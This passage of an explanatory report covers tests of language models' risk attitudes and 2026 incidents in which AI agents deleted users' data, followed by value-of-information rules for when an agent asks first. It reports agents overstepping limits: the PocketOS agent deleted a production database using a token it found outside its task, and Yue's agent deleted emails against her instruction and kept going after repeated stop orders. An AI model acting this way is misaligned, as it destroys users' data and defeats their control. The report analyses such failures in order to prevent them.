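Wang and colleagues repeated the questionnaire with a persona in the prompt. The cautious personas included a risk-averse investor planning for retirement, and the bold ones included an aggressive young trader.

| Model | No persona | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
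| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B | 27.8 | 25.0 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 24.9 | 21.5 | 31.4 |

Every model's score moved in the intended direction, but the cautious prompts lowered one model's score by 3 points and another's by 11. Even when told to be cautious, the mathematics model scored higher than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with no persona.

In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) gave Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire to three larger but now outdated models, 100 times for each persona. The table shows the average risk-tolerance scores.

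| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An individual investor | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

All three models put the risk-averse, risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas in the right order. This is an easy test because one question is directly about how willing the investor is to take risks, and a model can answer it by matching words.

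The result in the last row is more worrying if the model is used as an agent. Every model gave someone with no investing experience a lower score than someone described as risk-averse, although a beginner may be willing to take risks. Part of the drop comes from a question about investment knowledge. The personas also changed assumptions they didn't mention. Gemini gave the risk-seeking investor a much shorter time horizon than the risk-averse one, while GPT-4o gave the risk-seeking investor a longer one. A user who tells an agent "I like taking risks" could therefore get different assumptions about when they need their money back.

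*One Size Fits None* (2026) reports that models in the GPT-5.4 family recommended more similar portfolios to different clients than GPT-4o did, so newer models don't necessarily tailor their recommendations more closely to each client.

### Examples, further training and steering

A developer can show the model example choices that reflect a risk attitude instead of describing the attitude. Wang and colleagues put up to 40 such examples in the prompt and asked the model to follow the same attitude in a new choice. Accuracy didn't improve as they added examples. This matters because an agent is most likely to have this kind of evidence, in the form of a record of the user's past decisions. The experiment gives no reason to assume that larger models would learn more from the examples, though they might.

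Further training worked much better. The researchers chose a target utility function, used it to label the preferred option in each pair of lotteries, and trained the models on these labels in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to produce the preferred answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct matched the target on new lotteries after training. The last column shows how often the target function itself would match the labels, which is below 100% because the labels contain random noise.

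| Target | Fine-tuning | DPO | DPO, four options | Target function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, r = 1 | 83.4% | 92.2% | 77.8% | 94.3% |
| Slightly less cautious, r = 0.71 | 83.5% | 92.8% | 79.0% | 96.8% |
| Strongly risk-seeking, r = −5 | 92.3% | 98.3% | 82.6% | 99.9% |
| Exponential, mild caution | 73.0% | 92.1% | 82.3% | 98.7% |
| Exponential, strong caution | 68.0% | 90.9% | 83.5% | 98.6% |
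| Prospect theory | 85.2% | 92.6% | 72.7% | 94.7% |

(With four options, the target function's own score is lower in every row, and guessing gets 25%.)

DPO did better than fine-tuning in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. These scores don't prove that a model has learned the exact degree of caution. Someone with r = 1 and someone with r = 0.71 would make the same choice in most pairs, so a model could treat the two alike and still score well. Buchanan and Foster tested this more directly by training an open model towards preset levels of risk aversion. The levels implied by its choices afterwards closely matched the targets.

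DPO changed one model's answers about financial risks much more than its answers about health, ethics, leisure and social life. An agent trained on lotteries to copy a user's caution might therefore not be cautious with the user's files.

Training made little difference to scores on the investor questionnaire. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 28.9 after training to be strongly risk-seeking and 24.9 after training with r = 1, a gap of 4 points. Bold and cautious personas in the prompt had produced a gap of 27 points. A developer who looked only at the questionnaire would conclude that a sentence in the prompt works far better than training.

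Researchers have also tried adjusting a model's internal activity directly. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes an experiment that pushed the activity of Google's Gemma in a direction expected to raise its bets, and then in the opposite direction. Both pushes raised the average bet slightly and left the median unchanged, so this direction was not useful for controlling the bets.

### An auction where caution should change nothing

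Testing whether a persona changes decisions by the right amount requires knowing that amount, which is zero in a second-price auction. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a bidder values the prize at $30. If the best rival bid is $25, any higher bid wins the prize for $25, a gain of $5, and bidding $24 to be safe misses that gain. If the best rival bid is $35, bidding $36 wins the prize at a $5 loss. Bidding $30 is never worse than any other bid, whether the bidder is cautious or bold.

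Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, ran such auctions with four older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose values for the prize ranged from $0 to $49. They defined each persona with an example instead of an adjective. The risk-averse bidder "would only pay $4" for a coin toss worth $0 or $10, the risk-neutral one would pay $5, and the risk-seeking one $6. With the one-parameter curve, paying $4 implies r = 0.24. Someone with that r would make five safe choices on the Holt and Laury list, so the risk-averse persona was only about as cautious as the average participant.

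Without a persona, the models bid $2.67 too little on average. With the risk-averse persona, they bid $4.71 too little, and all four models' bids were further from the correct bid. The risk-seeking persona made Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $8.40 too much on average, but changed the other models' bids less. In a separate task, where students do best by ranking schools honestly, the risk-averse persona raised the share of school pairs ranked in the wrong order from 4.2% to about 18.8%.

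The models seem to have followed a stereotype that careful people bid low. That would be wrong even in an auction where winners pay their own bid, because caution is then a reason to bid more and make losing less likely. The share of bidders' written plans that mentioned risk rose from 29% to 99% under the risk-averse persona, so someone who read the plans would have thought the models were following their instructions. More capable models already bid close to their true values, and a persona may distort their bids less.

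### Preferences that don't work as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether the utilities that researchers infer from a model's choices affect what it does elsewhere. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from a particular country or adopting a particular policy, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing.

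Each model then did the same writing task twice. The tasks were essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the prompt and low in the other. Three language models judged the two pieces of work without knowing which was which.

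If the utilities worked as incentives, the work done for the preferred outcome should have won clearly more than half the time. It won 51.2% of 8,400 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The same method easily detected the effects of other changes to the prompt.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against a less preferred one | 51.2% |
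| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could therefore do better work when the prompt asked for it, and the judges could detect the improvement. Larger differences in utility didn't improve the work, and even the promise of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference either.

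The experiment shows that a utility function can predict a model's answers to a set of questions almost perfectly and still have no detectable effect on another kind of behaviour, in this case effort. It doesn't show that an agent will ignore a risk profile when it chooses between options. The utilities describe which outcomes a model prefers, and the experiment didn't measure attitudes to risk. An agent that selects a backup is also making a choice, which is closer to answering the original questions than effort is. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and what they refused to do.

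A developer who checks a risk profile only by questionnaire could make the same mistake. The questionnaire ranked Llama and Qwen in the wrong order, and its scores barely changed after training that had transformed lottery choices. A risk persona that would have passed a questionnaire check made bids worse. The developer has to test the agent on decisions like the ones it will make for its user.

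### A direction, an order or a quantity

In the published tests, telling a model to be "cautious" reliably shifts its questionnaire answers toward caution, though in the auctions it shifted models' behavior in a direction that caution didn't justify. Within one model, a risk-averse persona scores lower for risk-taking than a neutral one, which scores lower than a bold one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses a finer scale of seven instructions, from an absolute preference for certainty to an absolute preference for the maximum possible upside. Such a scale doesn't define how much average gain a model should give up for a "mild" preference for certainty compared with a "strong" one. The order of scores doesn't hold between models, so a developer who switches to a new model can't assume that the old wording will have the same effect.

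A word describing a risk attitude doesn't give a quantity. Neither the personas nor the examples gave the model a utility function to calculate with. Newer models might do this well, since they readily calculate average payoffs. For now, it is safer to have the language model describe the options and estimate what might happen, and have ordinary software apply the user's utilities and risk attitude.

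*OpenPM* (2026), a test system for agents that manage investments, does something similar with limits. It converts "conservative" into at most 5% of the portfolio in any one company, with 10% in cash, and "aggressive" into at most 25% in one company. The system enforces these limits, which is safer than relying on the model to follow them, since agents have broken rules that existed only in their instructions. But the 5% limit is still someone's choice, and a portfolio of 18 highly speculative companies would meet the conservative limits. If the system can't confidently interpret a user's description, it defaults to "balanced", which could expose a nervous retiree to more risk than they wanted.

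A developer who leaves the decision to the model can test how much risk the agent accepts by offering it choices on either side of the point where it should switch from a gamble to a sure option. If the user values a 50-50 chance of £100 or nothing at £25, the agent should refuse a sure £20 instead of the gamble and accept a sure £30. An agent that accepts a sure £10 is too cautious, even if it scores well on a questionnaire. The developer should also test the agent with lost files and leaked documents in place of money, and repeat the tests whenever the model changes.

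## Agents that deleted their users' data, and when an agent should ask

An agent with an accurate risk profile can still do great damage if it misjudges what an action will do or acts without checking. In 2026, agents deleted their users' data in at least four widely reported incidents, with different causes. The evidence is mostly posts by the people involved and press reports based on those posts, so it can't show how often such deletions happen.

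### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by its founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account of what happened there in April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found login credentials that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

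To do that, the agent needed a token, a key that lets a program send commands to Railway. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one command, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which customers were using, and its backups.

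The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The data survived. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes that the company keeps separate offsite backups in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 message confirming the recovery. Techzine reported that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the last few months of data, which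 matches Crane's first post, written about 30 hours after the deletion, but not the final outcome.

Accounts also differ on the date of the deletion, which was almost certainly April 24. Crane places it on a Friday, the day after April 23, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* also gives April 24. The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a report that gives "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday.

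More importantly, the sources disagree about what the agent was asked to do, though in neither version did anyone ask it to delete anything. According to The Zambian Observer's *AI Coding Agent Wipes Startup’s Production Database in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS asked the agent to fix the mismatched credentials. Crane, the better source, says the agent ran into the mismatch while doing another task. Abdelwahab likewise writes that deletion was the agent's idea for fixing something unrelated.

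When Crane asked the agent to explain, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. It hadn't checked whether other environments used the same volume, or read Railway's documentation. A language model writes such an explanation afterward, from the record of the conversation, so it may not describe what actually produced the command, but this one is consistent with the other facts. The agent also quoted an instruction never to run destructive commands unless the user explicitly requested them. That instruction was about git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it applied to a database volume only by extension.

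### An inbox, a project folder and a syllabus

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, had an OpenClaw agent running on a computer at home. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. The agent started deleting emails anyway. A screenshot on programmer Simon Willison's weblog shows her telling it to stop in three messages, a minute apart, while it kept issuing commands. She then ran to the computer and shut the agent down. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the agent itself wrote that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

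Yue blamed compaction, in which an agent replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the language model can continue. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the summary left out her instruction to wait.

Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes a later exchange that seems to contradict this. Yue asked whether the agent remembered her instruction, and it answered "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." However, her question had just repeated the instruction, so the answer doesn't prove that the agent still had it during the deletions. Compaction is a plausible reason the deletions began, but it doesn't explain why they continued after she told the agent to stop.

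In September, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. One job involved clearing out an old test folder containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. These junctions pointed to the live files, and the agent's cleanup followed them and deleted the files there. Only about 7,300 of the roughly 55,550 deleted files were meant to be removed. The deletion also destroyed the project's stored history, which the developer could have used to restore the files. The developer has since removed the post, and Cross (2026) notes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that nobody has independently verified the account.

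William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in old lecture notes, then went to lunch. NDTV's *Professor Asked Claude For Help. It Deleted His Lecture Notes Instead* reports that he came back to a message saying it had deleted his current syllabus and a year of class notes "by accident". He restored everything from Dropbox, which keeps earlier versions of files. Cross dates the incident to November 4 and notes that nobody has published which model or interface he used, so the exact cause is unknown.

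### Three causes, only one of which is about elicitation

An agent can delete something its user wanted to keep because the user never stated that preference. It can also lose or ignore a preference the user did state, or account for the user's preferences but wrongly predict what an action will do.

| Incident | What the user had asked for | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Yue's inbox | Suggest deletions, then wait | A stated preference lost, then ignored |
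| PocketOS database | A routine task, with no destructive commands unless requested | A false belief that the volume served only the staging environment |
| 48,218 project files | Work on copies and leave the originals alone | A false belief that the folders held only test files |
| Baude's course notes | Update the page numbers | Unknown, but probably an error in handling the files |

The PocketOS case also partly belongs with Yue's inbox, because the agent had an instruction that should have made it stop. As far as the reports show, Baude is the only one of the four who hadn't said anything about deleting files or leaving them alone. But the agent didn't need to interview him to know that a professor who wants new page numbers also wants to keep his syllabus.

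None of the four is clearly a failure of elicitation. Suppose the PocketOS agent had known that losing the production database would be as bad as losing £50,000. If it was certain that the volume held only test data, it would still have calculated an expected loss of zero and deleted the volume. If it had allowed a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss would have been £500, and it would have had good reason to check first. The fault was in the agent's estimate of the chance that it was wrong, which fits the evidence that agents greatly overestimate how likely their own work is to succeed.

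A real failure of elicitation is less dramatic. Suppose the wedding photographer asks an agent to free up space on her laptop, and it deletes the unedited pictures from weddings whose albums she delivered two years ago. The agent correctly predicts what the command will do, and she never told it to keep the pictures, but she had been planning to use them in a book. She may not notice they are gone for months, and the loss is unlikely to make the news. The famous cases are therefore a poor guide to how often agents misjudge what their users value.

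### When a question is worth its cost

The photographer's agent could have asked her about the old pictures. The value of information is how much an answer is expected to improve a decision, compared with deciding without it:

value of information = expected utility of deciding after the answer − expected utility of deciding now

The agent should ask if this is greater than the burden of asking. Questions in the preference interviews described earlier were chosen in a similar way, but here the agent has to decide whether to ask at all.

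Suppose a wrong deletion would cost the user £50,000, and answering a question costs £2 worth of time. Let p be the chance that the deletion is wrong. Deleting without asking has an expected cost of p × £50,000. If the user always gives the right answer, asking costs £2 and prevents the mistake. Acting without asking is therefore better only if

p × 50,000 < 2, or p < 1/25,000

This compares asking with deleting, but the agent could also leave the file where it is, which is sometimes best. Suppose a correct deletion would be worth £10 to the user because it frees up space. The table shows the expected value of each choice, before subtracting the £2 cost of asking.

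| Chance that the deletion is wrong | Delete without asking | Leave the file | Decide after the answer | Value of information | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | £9.50 | £0 | £10.00 | £0.50 | Delete |
| 1 in 25,000 | £8.00 | £0 | £10.00 | £2.00 | Delete or ask |
| 1 in 1,000 | −£40.01 | £0 | £9.99 | £9.99 | Ask |
| 1 in 10 | −£4,991 | £0 | £9.00 | £9.00 | Ask |
| 9 in 10 | −£44,999 | £0 | £1.00 | £1.00 | Leave the file |

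In the last row, the user would almost certainly refuse, so asking wastes their time. If the deletion were worth only £1, asking would never be worthwhile, because it costs £2. The agent should then leave the file alone unless the chance of a mistake was below about 1 in 50,000. An agent that considers only deleting and asking, and never leaving the file alone, will bother its user with questions about unnecessary deletions.

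An agent can rarely show that its chance of error is below 1 in 25,000. After n deletions without a mistake, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n, so it would need about 75,000 deletions in similar conditions without a mistake. Yue's agent worked for weeks on a test inbox, which differed from her real inbox in the one respect that mattered. Even 100 clean runs on the test inbox would rule out only error rates above about 3%.

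Under this calculation, an agent should therefore nearly always ask or not delete when a deletion is irreversible and the stakes are this high. The calculation is more useful for smaller losses. If a wrong deletion costs £200, the threshold is 1 in 100, and an agent with a good record on similar files could reasonably go ahead.

### What the rule takes for granted

The calculation assumes that the user reads the question. If the user reads it only half the time and otherwise clicks "yes", a question is worth half as much, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 12,500. This hardly changes when the agent should ask, but it leaves the user much less safe. With a 1% chance of a mistake, asking this user reduces the expected loss from £500 to £250, whereas asking a user who always reads the question would reduce it to zero. A user who approves everything automatically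 gets no protection from being asked, and one commenter on the Tom's Hardware report thought many new programmers work this way.

The user must also know the right answer. If the PocketOS agent had asked "Can I delete this staging volume to fix the credentials?", Crane might well have agreed, because the agent would have wrongly told him that the volume was for staging. He knew how much he valued the production database, but he had no reason to suspect that the volume held it. A useful question would have named the volume, listed the services that used it and warned that its backups would be deleted too. The agent would have had to look these things up first, which would probably have revealed the mistake before it asked him anything.

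The same rule applies to looking something up, which takes a few seconds of computing time and whose value depends on how likely it is to change the decision. An agent should usually look up facts about the computer and ask the user only about what they want.

Users answer less carefully when an agent asks too many questions. Suppose an agent plans 100 deletions, and one of them would cost £50,000. If it asks about all 100, the tired user might read only 40% of the questions properly, which leaves an expected loss of £30,000. If it asks about only the ten that look riskiest, the user might read 95% of them. Even if there is only a 90% chance that those ten include the dangerous deletion, the expected loss falls to £7,250. Each extra question costs more than £2 because it also makes the user less likely to read the others. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes taking numerical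 limits for a task from the request itself and from records of similar tasks, so the agent can avoid some questions.

The agent also has to wait for the answer and then follow it. Baude was at lunch, so an agent that asked him about the syllabus would have had to stop work until he returned. Yue's agent had an explicit instruction to wait, so another question would not have helped if it was going to continue anyway.

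### Undo changes the answer more than asking does

The £50,000 in the rule is the cost of an irreversible mistake. Railway already kept volumes for 48 hours after users deleted them on its website, but it deleted them immediately when a program sent the command directly. After the PocketOS incident, it extended the 48-hour delay to those commands too.

Suppose the user notices a mistake within 48 hours 95% of the time, and restoring the data then takes £20 worth of work. A wrong deletion then costs 0.05 × £50,000 + 0.95 × £20 = £2,519 on average, and the threshold for acting without asking rises from 1 in 25,000 to about 1 in 1,260. If the user can always restore the data, as Baude could with Dropbox, a wrong deletion costs £20 and the threshold rises to 1 in 10.

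The agent can often make this change itself by moving files to a holding folder instead of deleting them. This also protects against every cause in the earlier table, including ones the agent doesn't know about. It works less well for the photographer's old pictures, because she might not look for them until long after the 48 hours. Her agent would need a much longer delay or have to ask her. Undo also can't help with a leak, because a stranger who has read the information still knows it.

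### A controller that is unsure what the user values

Papamarkou and colleagues propose building the value-of-information rule into the software that directs an agent. A language model still writes code, reads files and suggests actions. A separate controller tracks probabilities and decides whether to act, call another tool, ask the user or stop. It seeks more information only when the expected improvement in the outcome outweighs the drawbacks of getting it.

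The controller has a prior over the user's unknown utilities, as in the preference interviews, and another over costs, such as the cost of calling a tool. It updates both from feedback, then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, averaging over its uncertainty about both the user and the task.

In an invented example, the photographer's agent is about to delete a folder that looks like a duplicate but has a 1% chance of being the only copy. The agent estimates a 90% chance that she values the folder at £20 and a 10% chance that she values it at £50,000. If it used only the more likely value, it would calculate an expected loss of 20p and delete the folder without asking. Averaging over both values gives a loss of 0.9 × £20 + 0.1 × £50,000 = £5,018 if the folder is the only copy. The expected loss from deleting it is then about £50, far more than the £2 cost of asking, so the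 agent should ask.

Feedback changes these numbers. Suppose the agent once deleted a similar folder and she objected. If she would object 80% of the time to losing something she valued highly, but only 5% of the time otherwise, her objection raises the probability of the higher value from 10% to 64%. If she had said nothing, the probability would have fallen to about 2%. Lowering it could be a mistake, because she may not have noticed that the folder was gone.

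The controller also has to decide how much to trust what a language model tells it. It starts with a probability for each possible state of the world, y, and updates it when it receives a message z:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × P(z | y)^α

P(z | y) is the probability that the model would send that message if y were true. The exponent α measures how reliable the source is. The controller counts the message fully at α = 1 and ignores it at α = 0. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest setting α according to how well the source predicted earlier outcomes.

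In a version of the PocketOS case with invented numbers, the controller starts with a 95% probability that only the staging environment uses the volume. A language model then reports that this is true. It would give that report 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, so the odds rise from 19 to 1 to 28.5 to 1 (19 × 0.9/0.6), a probability of 96.6%. If the controller asks the same model five times, gets the same report each time and counts every report fully, the probability rises to 99.3%. But the model is probably repeating one guess. If the controller weights each report by α = 0.2, the five together count as one, and the probability stays at 96.6%.

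Suppose the controller also checks Railway's own list of services, which is wrong 1% of the time. If the list also shows no production service, the odds become 28.5 × 99, or about 2,800 to 1. The chance of a mistake is still above the 1 in 25,000 threshold for an irreversible deletion, so the controller should ask first. With the 48-hour delay, the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,260, so the controller can go ahead.

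### What could go wrong with the controller

Papamarkou and colleagues acknowledge that the controller's probabilities will be wrong if its assumptions about the messages it receives are wrong, such as the 90% and 60% in the example. Several agents may also share a model, a prompt or a source of data, and a controller that treats their reports as independent will become overconfident. The paper recommends checking predictions regularly against outcomes, giving less weight to related evidence, and stopping or referring the decision to a person when the probabilities look fragile.

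The controller's estimates are easiest to check when outcomes are frequent. In the paper's main example, a program either passes its tests or fails them, so the controller can learn from a new result every few minutes. Correcting its estimates for a rare event, such as losing a production database, would take much longer.

The value of a long sequence of questions is also hard to calculate, so Papamarkou and colleagues would accept a controller that looks only one step ahead. Such a controller can miss a question that is useful only in combination with another, as in the two backup comparisons earlier. Users would see only simple controls, such as a confidence threshold or a cost scale. A user setting a cost scale from 1 to 10 would not know what the numbers refer to, which is the same problem as with rating the importance of privacy.

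The proposal is a position paper whose examples are meant as starting points for design. They don't show that an agent with such a controller would delete fewer files than one without it. The paper also takes the utilities as given when it works out which action is best. Feedback can correct a poor first guess about the value of ordinary files, but if a file is irreplaceable, the correction comes after the file is lost. The controller therefore still needs a reasonable prior for how much people value such files, and some way to ask the user.

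### Whether careful instructions are enough

Some developers think it is enough to instruct an agent to think before acting and ask when unsure, since language models can already plan, write code and reason about what might go wrong. Papamarkou and colleagues concede there is little evidence that the lack of explicit probabilities holds such agents back, especially on short tasks where mistakes are easy to fix. They regard instructions as a sensible default, but expect a controller to become worthwhile as tasks get longer, stakes rise and agents use more tools.

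The threshold calculation partly supports the case for instructions. When a mistake costs £50,000, the controller would almost always ask before an irreversible deletion, so the instruction "always ask before deleting anything you can't restore" would produce nearly the same decisions without any arithmetic. When a mistake costs less than £2, the controller would never ask, and an instruction can cover that too. The controller is most useful in between, where the right choice depends on whether the chance of error is 2% or 0.5%, and a language model can't reliably judge that difference on its own.

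The deletions weaken the case for instructions, because Yue, Crane and the Reddit developer had all given some. Crane concluded that such rules are only advisory. But the three failures aren't equally strong evidence against instructions. Yue's agent acted against a clear instruction. The Reddit developer's instruction was also clear, but the agent apparently didn't detect that it was working on the original files. An instruction to check what each folder linked to before deleting it might have saved them. A controller that assigned no probability to hidden links between folders would also have deleted the files.
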